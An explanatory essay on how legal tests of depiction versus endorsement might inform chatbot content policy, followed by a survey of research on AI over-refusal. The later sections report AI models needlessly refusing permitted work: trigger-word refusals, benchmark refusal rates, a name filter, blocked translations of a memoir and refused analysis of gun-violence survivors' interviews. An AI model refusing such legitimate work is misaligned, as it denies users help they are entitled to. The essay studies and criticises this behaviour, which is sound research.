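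The ruling depended on Paladin's intent as well as the book's function. For the purposes of the appeal, Paladin had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book, and Luttig assumed that it would not be liable merely because it could foresee misuse. He thought a jury could also infer intent from the book's promotion of murder, its lack of any other genuine use and Paladin's marketing, a kind of evidence that the US Supreme Court had accepted in *Ginzburg v. United States* (1966). No jury considered the evidence. IBPA's *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case* recounts that the Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal, the publisher's insurer decided not to risk a trial, and Paladin withdrew the book.

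Luttig's own conduct is better evidence that operational content stays dangerous whatever surrounds it. He quoted the manual at length to condemn it, but left out parts of the passages to reduce the danger to the public. No reader could have mistaken his opinion for an endorsement of murder, yet he didn't think his disapproval made the full instructions safe to print.

### What the tests have in common

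Five factors recur in these cases, though not every court used all of them:

| Factor | How courts used it | What a chatbot can tell from one request |
|---|---|---|
| Whole work | The French court weighed a few passages against all of *Madame Bovary* | It has the text it writes, but usually not the rest of the user's book |
| Narrative distance | The Versailles court separated Orelsan from his characters | It can often find the signs in the text |
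| Purpose | The European Court considered what Jersild's item appeared to be for | It can judge the apparent purpose, but not what the user privately intends |
| Audience | Jersild's programme was for well-informed viewers | It knows only what the user reveals |
| Function | Luttig treated *Hit Man* as instruction in murder | It can usually judge this from the text |

Function is the easiest to assess from a single text, because it doesn't require judging the text's attitude. If a scene explains how to make a working bomb, the model can ignore whether the narrator is a hero or a fool. It may still need technical knowledge to tell working instructions from plausible nonsense.

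Narrative distance is harder to judge, but the text can contain evidence of it. A narrator may contradict himself, another character may answer him, or the scene may show something he fails to notice. If a narrator in the manner of Houellebecq sneers at a woman in a hijab on a bus, then mentions that he hasn't spoken to anyone for nine days, the sneer is no less nasty, but the reader has a reason to look at him as well as at her. A chatbot has an advantage over a court here because it can write this distance into the scene. It shouldn't do so mechanically, though. If it promptly punished every unpleasant narrator, it would produce poor imitations of Houellebecq and the kind of fiction Pinard wanted from Flaubert.

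An output check often does not have the whole work to judge. *Madame Bovary* first appeared as a magazine serial between October and December 1856, and readers who reached the mirror passage that autumn could not have known that Emma would die of arsenic. An output check that receives one chapter of a user's novel also cannot see how the story ends, so it should not treat the absence of condemnation in that chapter as endorsement. The user can describe the rest of the plot, but may be making it up.

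The missing context matters more when the page could do harm on its own. If there is no novel, the bus scene is still only a page about a bitter man. A polished sermon urging Muslims to attack their neighbours is riskier, even if the user says a later chapter refutes it, because a recruiter could post the sermon without that chapter.

A stated purpose is useful when the requested text fits it. "This is for a novel" explains a request for a racist character's monologue at a family dinner. It explains much less if the user wants the monologue as a leaflet with a slogan and a meeting place, and it then resembles Paladin's disclaimer, "for academic study only!"

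The audience is the factor a chatbot has the least information about. The 2006 offence concerns statements published to the public, whereas a chatbot's text goes to a single user in a private chat, who may keep it or post it to thousands of people. In the 2026 case, the other defendant, ABJ, had given a speech in Brighton, and the *Daily Mail* put edited footage of it online. The Supreme Court held that she had directed her words at the crowd, not at the people who watched the footage. A court can investigate whom a speaker meant to address, but a chatbot has to rely on clues in the request, such as "for my group's new members".

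The author's reputation is not one of the five factors. Courts sometimes considered what a writer or publisher privately intended, as with Orelsan's interviews and Paladin's concession. In those cases they were deciding whether to hold that person responsible, which is a good reason to consider intent. New Zealand's censors classify publications, and their test doesn't count the creator's intention. An output check also classifies a text, so *Moonen* is probably its closest legal model.

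### Whether a private company should use these tests

An obvious objection is that these rules restrain governments or define crimes, and a chatbot company is neither a government nor a criminal court. The European Convention limits what Denmark may punish, but it doesn't require Meta to write a scene for Antoine Gallimard. A company can lawfully refuse to write many things that would be lawful to publish.

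The objection is correct about what companies must do, but it treats two steps in the legal tests as one. A court first works out what a text conveys and then decides whether that is bad enough to punish. A company can set its own standard at the second step. It might refuse any text that endorses racial discrimination, including text that American law would protect. It could also act on weaker evidence than a criminal court needs, because being refused is much less serious than being convicted.

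Meta's safety classifier uses the word "endorse", so someone or something has to decide whether a text endorses what it depicts. A company that declined to make that judgement would have to ban depiction as well, and would then refuse a novel about the victims of racism whenever a racist spoke in it. Private bodies already borrow from public law for this reason. Meta's Oversight Board assesses the company's decisions against international human rights standards, although the treaties behind them bind states rather than companies.

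A more practical worry is that the tests are too difficult for a machine. Courts have months to decide and lawyers to argue each side, but the European judges still split twelve to seven over Jersild and thirteen to four over Lindon, and French courts first convicted Orelsan and then acquitted him. A chatbot has to decide in seconds, and it will make mistakes, particularly with irony. But disputes that reach a senior court are unusually close, while most requests for a villain's speech or a bleak narrator would never have interested a prosecutor. The divided votes therefore make the tests look less reliable than they would be on ordinary requests.

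A policy needs a default for cases that remain doubtful. New Zealand's censors must favour expression when a case is marginal. A company could choose the opposite default, perhaps only for texts that attack real people, but it should publish that choice. Otherwise a user can't tell whether a refusal means that the text was classed as endorsement or that the case was doubtful.

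## When the law lets the author's identity count

The law sometimes takes the author into account, though American judges have mostly refused to let a writer's crimes count against a book, and some have limited the use of violent lyrics against the people who wrote them. The US Supreme Court once considered a publisher's advertising in deciding whether his books were obscene, British judges upheld a ban on broadcasting certain people's voices, and the European Court of Human Rights counted a dead poet's fame in favor of his pornographic novel. These rulings mostly concerned people who had written, sold or spoken the disputed words. An author whom a user asks a chatbot to imitate has done none of those things, so the judges' reasons matter more here than the outcomes.

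### Criminals who sell their stories

In 1977 New York passed a law to stop criminals from getting rich by telling their stories. Legislators were thinking of David Berkowitz, a serial killer who called himself Son of Sam. If an accused or convicted person contributed to a book about the crime, the publisher had to pay that person's earnings to a state board. The board held the money for victims who won damages within five years.

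Henry Hill, a gangster who became a government witness, told his story for the book *Wiseguy*, later the basis of the film *Goodfellas*. The New York State Crime Victims Board ordered the publisher, Simon & Schuster, to hand over all the money it owed him. In *Simon & Schuster, Inc. v. Members of the New York State Crime Victims Board* (1991), all eight US Supreme Court justices who took part agreed that the law behind the order violated freedom of speech.

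The Court accepted that the state had a compelling interest in compensating victims from the fruits of crime. But it saw little reason to take only the money a criminal earned by talking about the crime, since savings or a house could compensate victims just as well. The law was also far too broad. It covered a work on any subject if the author mentioned the crime in passing, and it treated anyone who admitted a crime in print as a convicted criminal, even if they were never prosecuted. FIRE's *Simon & Schuster, Inc. v. Members of the New York State Crime* notes that the Court named *The Autobiography of Malcolm X* and Thoreau's *Civil Disobedience* among the books the law would have covered. It would also have covered Saint Augustine's *Confessions*, in which he regrets stealing pears.

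A chatbot company that refused to imitate anyone who had committed a crime would also have to decide which crimes were serious enough to count, or it would have to refuse to imitate Malcolm X and Thoreau. Spotify gave up on a similar task within a month.

Still, the ruling is weaker support for ignoring identity than its result suggests. The Court objected mainly to the special burden the law put on one subject. It said the government's power to impose such burdens "does not vary with the identity of the speaker" in response to the board's argument that the law applied to any business, not just the media. The Court also didn't protect Hill's income as such. The US Department of Justice's *The First Amendment Problems of "Son Of Sam" Laws* explains that courts can still reach an offender's book earnings through ordinary fines and restitution orders, as long as they don't single those earnings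 out. Victims can then get the money without anyone deciding whether the offender should have told the story.

### Judging a writer by violent lyrics

Under an author-based rule, an AI draws conclusions about a text from its author. Prosecutors sometimes do the reverse, drawing conclusions about a defendant from his lyrics.

In November 2005 someone shot Lamont Peterson seven times in Willingboro, New Jersey. Peterson, a drug dealer, said the gunman was Vonte Skinner, his group's enforcer. Police found three notebooks of violent rap lyrics in Skinner's car, many of them in the voice of a character called "Real Threat". Skinner had written many of the lyrics long before the shooting. A detective read long passages to the jury, which convicted Skinner of attempted murder.

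In *State v. Skinner* (2014), the Supreme Court of New Jersey unanimously agreed that Skinner should have a new trial. The court wrote that nobody would presume Bob Marley had shot a sheriff or Edgar Allan Poe had buried a man under his floorboards. It held that lyrics can be evidence only if their specific details have a "strong nexus" to the crime and their value as evidence outweighs the prejudice they cause. One of Skinner's verses described a victim shot repeatedly in the head and ribs, but the court treated it as fiction because the state had no evidence that Skinner had done anything he rapped about.

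The court contrasted Skinner with two other men. A Kentucky man had filmed himself rapping for nearly seven minutes about murdering his wife, and an Indiana man's lyrics described police pulling a body out of his car's trunk, where his stepmother's body was found. Both men's lyrics matched the crime, while Skinner's mainly suggested that he was the kind of person who might shoot someone.

Jurors may find that suggestion hard to resist, particularly with rap. In a 1996 experiment, the psychologist Carrie Fried showed people the words of an old folk song about a man who shoots a deputy. They objected more when she labelled the words as rap than as country music, although the text was identical.

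The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2799* (2022) extended similar protection to all kinds of creative expression. The bill created *Evidence Code section 352.2*, which requires judges to consider that a work has minimal value as a truthful account unless it dates from near the time of the crime, is similar enough to the crime, or contains factual detail that wasn't public. They must also consider the risk that jurors will treat the work as proof of a violent character.

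The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2026), known as the PACE Act, goes further. It took effect on 1 October 2026 and excludes a defendant's creative work from evidence unless the judge finds, among other things, that the defendant meant it literally and that it is closely connected to the alleged crime in time and facts. If the work is derivative, the judge must find that the defendant meant to adopt its literal meaning. A defendant who had copied another rapper's threats for fun would therefore have grounds to keep them out. However, the Act covers only work eligible for copyright, and American copyright requires a human author. A verse a chatbot wrote on request might get no protection, although it is even weaker evidence of the defendant's own thoughts.

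Courts without such a statute still admit lyrics, including some that have their own strict tests. In July 2026 a Dallas judge considered whether to admit songs by Yella Beezy, whom prosecutors accused of hiring someone to kill another rapper. Duke (2026), in *Most of Yella Beezy's rap lyrics can't be used as evidence*, reported that the judge excluded most of the lyrics. Paul (2026), in *Judge rules Yella Beezy's rap lyrics to be used*, emphasised that the judge admitted some, along with interviews and social media posts. In October an appeals court upheld Billy Barrino's life sentence and rejected his challenge to the use of rap lyrics at his trial (Paul, 2026, *Rap Lyrics Deemed Admissible In North Carolina Murder Case*).

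Some judges also accept looser connections between lyrics and a crime than New Jersey does. Law360's *Rapper's Lyrics Rhymed With The Crimes, 8th Circ. Says* describes a federal ruling that lyrics by the Arkansas rapper Bankroll Freddie were admissible because they showed he knew drug and gun terms. Knowing such terms seems like weak evidence of a crime, since a novelist could learn them from a few albums.

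Prosecutors in England and Wales used drill and rap lyrics against 252 defendants between 2020 and 2023, according to BBC figures cited by Overton (2026) in *Violent Music is Not Evidence of Violent Crime*. London's Metropolitan Police argues that some musicians reveal real information about violent crimes. Overton accepts that a lyric might deserve weight if it includes a detail known only to the murderer, but objects to using songs to show what sort of person the defendant is. The think tank JUSTICE has started a project against using rap as evidence, with the University of Oxford and the group United Borders, according to So (2026) in *Legal thinktank initiates watershed project discouraging rap's use as criminal evidence*.

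In a style request, the user is in Skinner's position. A teenager who asks a chatbot for a verse about shooting a rival, in the style of a drill rapper, has given very little evidence of a plan to shoot anyone. If the request names a classmate, a street corner and a time tonight, the evidence is much stronger. The rapper's criminal record makes little difference in either case.

### How a seller presents a work

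In the early 1960s Ralph Ginzburg published an expensive magazine about sex called *Eros*, a newsletter called *Liaison*, and *The Housewife's Handbook on Selective Promiscuity*, a woman's account of her sex life. He tried to get mailing privileges in the Pennsylvania villages of Intercourse and Blue Ball because their names would help sales. Advertisements for the *Handbook* promised a refund if Post Office censorship kept the book from arriving.

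In *Ginzburg v. United States* (1966), the US Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold Ginzburg's conviction and five-year prison sentence for mailing obscene material. The majority assumed that the publications might not have been obscene on their own, but held that in a close case a court could also consider how the seller had presented them. Advertising that promises arousal encourages people to read for arousal, and it makes a seller harder to believe when he later tells a court that the book's real value is medical.

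The *Handbook* shows how much this mattered. Its author first printed it privately and offered it to members of medical and psychiatric associations as an aid to therapy. She sold over 12,000 copies, several professionals testified that they found it useful, and the Post Office took no action against her. Ginzburg sold the same book to the general public as erotica and was convicted.

The Court based its decision on what Ginzburg had done with these publications. Neither the text alone nor his reputation settled the matter. The Court gave no weight to the profit he made, and the prosecutor conceded that there would have been no case over the *Handbook* if Ginzburg had mailed it only to doctors.

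On the same day, in *Memoirs v. Massachusetts*, the Supreme Court reversed a finding that the eighteenth-century novel *Fanny Hill* was obscene. The Court had no evidence about how the book was sold, and it added that evidence of commercial exploitation might lead to a different result in another case.

Justice Douglas, dissenting in *Ginzburg*, wrote that a book "should stand on its own", whatever the reasons for writing it or the tricks used to sell it. He couldn't imagine an advertisement that would make the Song of Solomon less worthy of protection. Justice Black objected that Ginzburg could not have known that he was committing a crime. Black's objection is powerful against a prison sentence but weaker against a chatbot's refusal, because a user can explain or reword the request. A company should still publish any rule about how requests are presented.

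### Voices kept off the air in Britain

From October 1988 to September 1994, the British government barred broadcasters from airing the voices of people who represented certain organisations in Northern Ireland. These included the IRA, loyalist paramilitaries and Sinn Féin, a legal political party with an elected member of Parliament. The ban also applied to anyone else whose words supported one of the organisations. It made exceptions for speeches in Parliament and for election campaigns.

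Broadcasters could still report what these people said. They often showed Gerry Adams, Sinn Féin's president, while an actor read his exact words, sometimes in time with his lips.

Several journalists challenged the ban, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected their case in *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Brind* (1991). The government had argued that interviews with supporters of terrorism offended viewers (especially after an attack), gave terrorists undeserved publicity, made support for terrorism look like a legitimate political opinion, and intimidated some people. Lord Bridge thought the ban's interference with free speech was limited because it affected only how broadcasters presented the words. He also understood why journalists found the dubbing irritating and thought it achieved little.

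The decision doesn't show that the ban was wise. The European Convention on Human Rights was not yet part of British law, so the judges mainly decided whether a reasonable minister could have imposed the ban, not whether its benefits outweighed its harms.

The ban showed that a restriction on a speaker restricts little once someone else may say the same words. Any danger in Adams's arguments remained when an actor read them, and if his voice gave them authority, his face on the screen probably gave them most of it. Researchers at the Glasgow University Media Group found that Sinn Féin's appearances on television news did fall by more than half in the first year, but that probably had more to do with the trouble of dubbing and broadcasters' caution than with any difference between the voices.

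The part of the order that dealt with content also caused problems, because a content-based rule can only be as good as its definition of support. The regulator of commercial broadcasting used that part to keep a song by the Pogues off the air because the song said that six men convicted of bombing pubs in Birmingham were innocent. The Court of Appeal quashed their convictions in 1991.

The actor in the dubbed interview gave Adams's real opinions in a different voice, while a chatbot writing a pastiche would put new words into something like Adams's voice. Refusing the pastiche wouldn't deprive Adams of a platform, because he wouldn't be the one speaking.

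### When fame helps a book

An author's reputation can also work in a book's favour. In 1999 the Turkish publisher Rahmi Akdaş brought out a translation of *The Eleven Thousand Rods*, an erotic novel by the French poet Guillaume Apollinaire that depicts sadomasochism, vampirism and the sexual abuse of children. A Turkish court fined him for publishing obscene material. In *Akdaş v. Turkey* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights found that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression.

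The Court normally gives governments wide discretion to protect morals, because moral standards differ between countries. Here it held that Turkey had gone too far by keeping Turkish readers from a work that belonged to Europe's literary heritage. It considered Apollinaire's international reputation, the century that had passed since the novel first appeared in France, and its publication in many countries and languages. It also mentioned the novel's inclusion in the Pléiade, a prestigious French series of classics.

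American obscenity law tests the value of the work itself, though the author's fame can be evidence of that value. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and "lacks serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value". Critics may testify that an author is important, but fame is neither necessary nor sufficient for a work to have serious value.

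Suppose an unknown novelist in Ohio had written *The Eleven Thousand Rods* last year. The book should have the same literary value under *Miller* as Apollinaire's. But it would have no translations, no place in a series of classics and no century of readers, so it would lack almost everything that helped the Turkish publisher in *Akdaş*.

Considering reputation made sense in *Akdaş* because the Court was deciding whether one country could withhold a book that readers elsewhere had long been able to buy. A long history in print is some evidence that a book is valuable and that societies can tolerate it. A new chatbot scene in Apollinaire's style has no such history, and any value it has must come from its content, so *Miller*'s question about serious value suits it better. Apollinaire's fame would not excuse a new scene of child abuse, and Céline's pamphlets are no reason to refuse a harmless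 page about a bus station.

### When the named author had no part in the text

Most of the legal reasons for considering identity don't apply to an author who is only named in a request. New York wanted to keep criminals from profiting, but a killer earns nothing when a chatbot imitates him. If a company paid a convicted murderer to license an official imitation, there would be a good case for sending the money to his victims, but that would not require refusing anyone's request.

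Presentation matters, but it is the user and the company who present a chatbot's text. Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a narrator in the manner of Houellebecq sneers at Muslims, then asks for an advertisement recommending the scene as the truth about Muslims. The advertisement is good evidence of what the user wants the scene to do, much as Ginzburg's circulars were good evidence of his aims. It would be equally good evidence if the user had asked for a narrator in the manner of Agatha Christie.

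The invoked author's identity matters most when readers may think the author is really speaking. The British government worried about intimidation, and a threat is more frightening if it seems to come from someone able to carry it out. A letter demanding money from a shopkeeper is more dangerous if it appears to come from a local paramilitary leader. A labelled parody in which the same leader complains about parking doesn't have that effect. A rule against deceptive impersonation would block a user's request for the letter but allow a request for the parody.

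Offence is harder to dismiss, because a text can hurt people even if the person it imitates gains nothing and nobody is deceived. A comic monologue in a murderer's voice might distress the victim's family, particularly soon after the killing. That is a reason for care with material about recent victims, especially if the user plans to publish the monologue rather than keep it private. But a joke about the murder in P.G. Wodehouse's style could hurt the family just as much, and a scene in the murderer's voice that made his cruelty plain might be part of a novel the family would want people to read.

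## What refusal systems react to in practice

A policy may tell a chatbot to judge requests by their content, but the chatbot can still react to an alarming word, a sensitive topic or a person's name instead. Researchers have measured reactions to words and topics far more thoroughly than reactions to names. A separate question is whether a notorious name makes a model's text more harmful. If it does, a company has some reason to be wary of the name.

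### Tests for needless refusals

Systematic testing for over-refusal began in 2023, when Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest. It contains 250 harmless prompts that look a little like harmful ones, and 200 harmful prompts for comparison. Some of the harmless prompts use a violent verb innocently, for example to ask how to kill a computer process. Others ask for information that would be private if the person were real, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models were relying too heavily on particular words.

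A year later Justin Cui and colleagues released OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 prompts written by language models that seem harmful but aren't. It includes a hard set of about 1,300 prompts, chosen because leading models of the time tended to refuse them.

By August 2026, current models had almost stopped refusing XSTest's harmless prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* gives refusal rates for six models on XSTest, OR-Bench's hard set and a newer collection called FalseReject. An answer counted as a refusal only if two other models both judged it one.

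| Share of harmless prompts refused | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard set | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

These figures leave out prompts that a separate filter stopped. Opus 5's filter blocked another 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, so it caused nearly three quarters of the refusals a user would have seen on that set. The other models' filters blocked far fewer.

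Developers have had three years to train on prompts like XSTest's, which may be why models now do well on it and much worse on FalseReject. All three collections consist of prompts written or chosen to provoke refusals, so they don't measure how often models refuse ordinary users' requests.

Refusal rates also depend on how researchers count refusals. Across all prompts, including harmful ones, GPT-5 mini's rate was 32.8% when a program searched for stock refusal phrases and 20.9% when the judging models assessed the responses. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal and then answers anyway. The program undercounted Opus 5's refusals because Opus 5 words them more conversationally.

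In some specialist subjects, refusals are much more common. *RefusalBench* (2026) sent identical biology prompts to a range of models and found refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9%. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the prompts the testers wrote as legitimate research requests but only 51.9% of the borderline ones. If refusals tracked risk, the borderline rate would be higher. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that refusals lowered Fable 5's raw scores below those of three other models. On one set of medical questions, Fable 5 missed 258, and the other three models all answered 215 of those correctly.

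Fable 5 also refused 80% of the items in *GlobeBench* (2026), which has models simulate environments in text, and its successor Fable 5.1 refused 41%. Nearly all the refusals cited restrictions on cybersecurity content. Some items may have been risky, so these weren't necessarily over-refusals. Developers worry about serious misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and a model that often refuses requests about viruses may readily write a bleak short story.

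Studies differ on whether refusing more prompts makes models safer. Cui and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models. Al Hasan and Biswas (*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, 2026) tested 21 open models, many of them older, and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of its harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B kept both rates below 1%. The two studies used different models and measures, so they don't contradict each other outright, but Qwen's result shows that a model can avoid harmful answers without refusing many harmless requests.

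### The effect of a single word

Röttger and colleagues' suspicion about particular words now has much stronger support. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how much one word can change the refusal rates of eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. Because answers vary by chance, each model answered every prompt at least ten times.

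In one experiment, the researchers took 130 requests that a public dataset labels as harmful but that all eight models had answered at least some of the time. They added a word to the end of each request that was associated with harm but irrelevant to what the user wanted. Refusals rose in every model, by 10 percentage points in the smallest and 49 in the largest. The effect was weaker when the word was in the middle of the request.

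The models refused more harmful requests, but for a bad reason. In a separate chat, the researchers asked one Qwen model which word had got into the prompt by accident. Even on the prompts where it almost always picked the right word, adding that word at the end raised refusals by 33 points.

Another experiment used harmless OR-Bench prompts that the models refused. The researchers replaced one ordinary word in each prompt with a synonym that had no harmful associations, and the refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word the models barely reacted to changed the refusal rate by 2 points at most.

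Synonyms are rarely exact, though, and an independent model rated only 61% of the edited prompts as still making the same request. On that 61%, refusals fell by 2 to 16 points. Some of the original effect therefore probably came from changes in meaning, but much of it did not. Surface cues can also make refusals less likely, including for harmful requests.

Zhang and colleagues looked inside the models for the cause. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers just before the model began its answer, once with a harm-related word at the end of the prompt and once with a neutral word of the same length:

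shift = (numbers with "bomb") − (numbers with "garden")

They did this for 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words. The shifts had a large part in common, whereas they would have pointed in unrelated directions if each word had its own separate effect. In the model the researchers studied most closely, 95% of the shifts for new words in new prompts pointed the same way. When the researchers added the common shift to the numbers for an unaltered prompt, refusals rose in all eight models, by 4 to 39 points. The shift therefore helps cause refusals.

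They also ranked more than 70,000 words by the size of the shift each one produced. They then added each of ten top-ranked words to 20 harmless prompts that the model almost never refused. Refusals were 37 points higher than with neutral words. Most of the ten were sexual terms or slurs, but one was "antisemitic", which is hard to avoid in a discussion of Céline's pamphlets.

In almost all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. It misread the request, which is slightly different from reacting to a stray word alone. A model could make the same mistake when a user asks for a page in the style of an antisemitic novelist, by taking "antisemitic" to describe the page rather than the novelist.

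The study covered only English prompts and fairly small open models. It wasn't about authors' names, so it can't show whether "Céline" has the same kind of effect as "antisemitic".

Whether a model refuses also depends on what the request is for. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* examined 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused to provide something usable, such as instructions or a script. In 263 of them, the model stopped refusing when a rewritten prompt asked only for an explanation of the same topic, presumably with many of the same alarming words. Current models evidently react both to what the requested text would do and to the words in the request.

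Models sometimes refuse requests even when they understand them. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, such as a workplace rule that an employer had changed retroactively. The models refused 75.4% of them. In most cases they discussed why the rule didn't deserve obedience, but they often refused anyway. Some people would defend these refusals, since the requests did involve breaking rules. Still, the result suggests that a model may recognize a cruel narrator as a character and refuse to write him.

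### Groups, books and people

The name of a group can trigger a refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. Another Llama model refused to answer a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. The percentages don't isolate the effect of a group's name, because the prompts about different groups also differed in other ways. But that user's message contained little else that could have triggered a refusal.

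The large study closest to the question of authors concerns books that people have tried to remove from American schools and libraries. For *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) chose 200 such books and 200 others of similar period and genre. They asked six models 17 questions about each book, giving its title and author, and collected 40,800 answers.

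Only 30 of the answers were outright refusals. Based on the difference the study reports between the two groups, that works out to 27 for the challenged books and 3 for the others. The challenged books drew nine times as many refusals, but still only about one per 750 questions. If a controversial title and its author's name were enough to make these models refuse, the researchers would have found far more refusals.

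The models used cautionary language 8 to 15 percentage points more often in answers about the challenged books than in answers about the unchallenged ones. The largest gap, 19 points, came from a question that asked why the book "has been challenged or restricted in some places", which is close to asking for a list of objections. When asked about each book's most explicit scenes, the models gave slightly more warnings for the unchallenged books.

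About 65% of the challenged books contain sexual content, compared with about 5% of the others, so some of the extra warnings were accurate. Yu and colleagues also detected warnings by searching for phrases such as "mature content", which could count a sentence saying that a book has none. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a book's reputation from the effect of its content. The researchers also asked for information about existing books, which is easier to agree to than a request for a new chapter in the same style.

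The clearest case of a name causing refusals is still the filter that stopped ChatGPT at "David Mayer" in late 2024. Ars Technica found that it also blocked the names Jonathan Turley, Brian Hood, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* points out that Zittrain is a Harvard law professor who has written extensively about AI.

Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?*, a New York Times report from December 2024, describes ChatGPT's refusal to say the name of David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester who had died the year before. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used the name as an alias, and the professor's family said this had disrupted his travel, bank transactions and letters. OpenAI wouldn't say whether the block was connected to him, only that the name had been mistakenly flagged for privacy protection.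 Zittrain said he had never asked OpenAI to exclude him. Turley, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to accusations of sexual harassment, found it chilling that the program had defamed academics and then in effect erased them.

After OpenAI lifted the block on Mayer, someone asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to say the name. It replied that it wasn't sure, and that it could normally mention any name unless the matter was harmful or private. At the time it still couldn't say "Jonathan Turley". The filter ran outside the model, so the model had no information about it.

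OpenAI seems to have built the filter to protect the people on the list, so it was a crude rights-based rule. ChatGPT's refusals since July 2026 to imitate named novelists probably have a similar purpose. Both cases show that a name can decide the result, but not that a chatbot has refused a request because the named person is disreputable. The best-known evidence for that is still Gallimard's anecdote about Houellebecq.

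### The same text from a different source

A name can also change how a model judges an existing text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, from lockdowns to the war in Ukraine. The same four models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unspecified AI, or to one of the four models by name.

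Average agreement was above 90% for every combination of models when no source was given. It fell in all four models when the statement was attributed to "a person from China". The biggest overall fall, about 6 points, was in DeepSeek Reasoner, which is itself Chinese. On international politics, agreement fell by 24 points in DeepSeek, 14 in Grok 2 and 3 in OpenAI's o3-mini. Mistral's fall of 4.5 points was not statistically significant. But on the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese source.

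In one example, DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when the same words were attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should uphold the principle that Taiwan is part of China. This suggests that the second score reflected whether the speaker should be making the argument, rather than the argument's merits.

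These ratings measure agreement, and the study didn't test refusals. A model can readily write a speech it would rate at 0%, and it might refuse to write something it rates as true, such as a method for making a poison. So the study doesn't show that a model would refuse more requests if they named a Chinese author.

The result matters more for output checks and for the scoring system in OpenAI's safe-completion training, because it is some evidence that a named author could sway a model's grades. But Germani and Spitale varied nationality, not individual reputation, so the size of any effect for Céline is unknown.

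People also react to names. In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues asked researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, who was then little known. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw neither name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's. All the reviewers had the full text, which in principle could have made much of the information in the names redundant, but a paper's quality is hard to judge and they evidently relied on the names. A company that replaced its automatic grader with human moderators would still have this problem unless it hid the author's name from them.

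Literary judgement seems just as vulnerable. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident on a bus in dozens of styles, along with rival versions written by GPT-4. Both human readers and AI models favoured passages labelled as human-written, regardless of who had written them.

### Translations, memoirs and testimony

Documented refusals of serious literary and historical work mostly involve what a text depicts rather than who wrote it. Osman Agha was an Ottoman subject who spent eleven years as a prisoner of war in Austria and finished his memoirs in 1724. For *LLMs for Translation*, Tekgürler (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate the book into English, one sentence at a time. After two attempts, 174 of 755 sentences, or 23%, remained untranslated. When the source was a German edition, 19% remained untranslated,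 so the obscurity of Ottoman Turkish wasn't the main reason.

Gemini's filter scored each sentence for hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexual content. The sentences it blocked as sexual came largely from the part of the book where Osman grows close to an Austrian noblewoman. The sentences it blocked for a mix of the other three categories clustered around his capture and escape. The filter reacted to real features of the text, but it scored each sentence without the surrounding story. An English translation of the whole book had been on sale since 2021.

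Asking for a faithful translation can make a model refuse more often. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 3% of requests to translate informal online writing, and up to 8% when the instructions told it to preserve the profanity. The target language can also matter. In *MultiSlav* (2025), a test of older models, a filter allowed a Polish translation of "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" but blocked the Czech one.

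*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) describes a public health study in which researchers asked models to find themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence, many of them young Black men. On average, the models refused 44% of the requests. They almost always refused when a transcript contained even one racial slur, although the speakers weren't using it as an insult. The researchers had explained who they were and what they wanted, but some models still replied that they could not discuss content that "promotes or glorifies violence", mistaking survivors' accounts of being shot for endorsements of violence.

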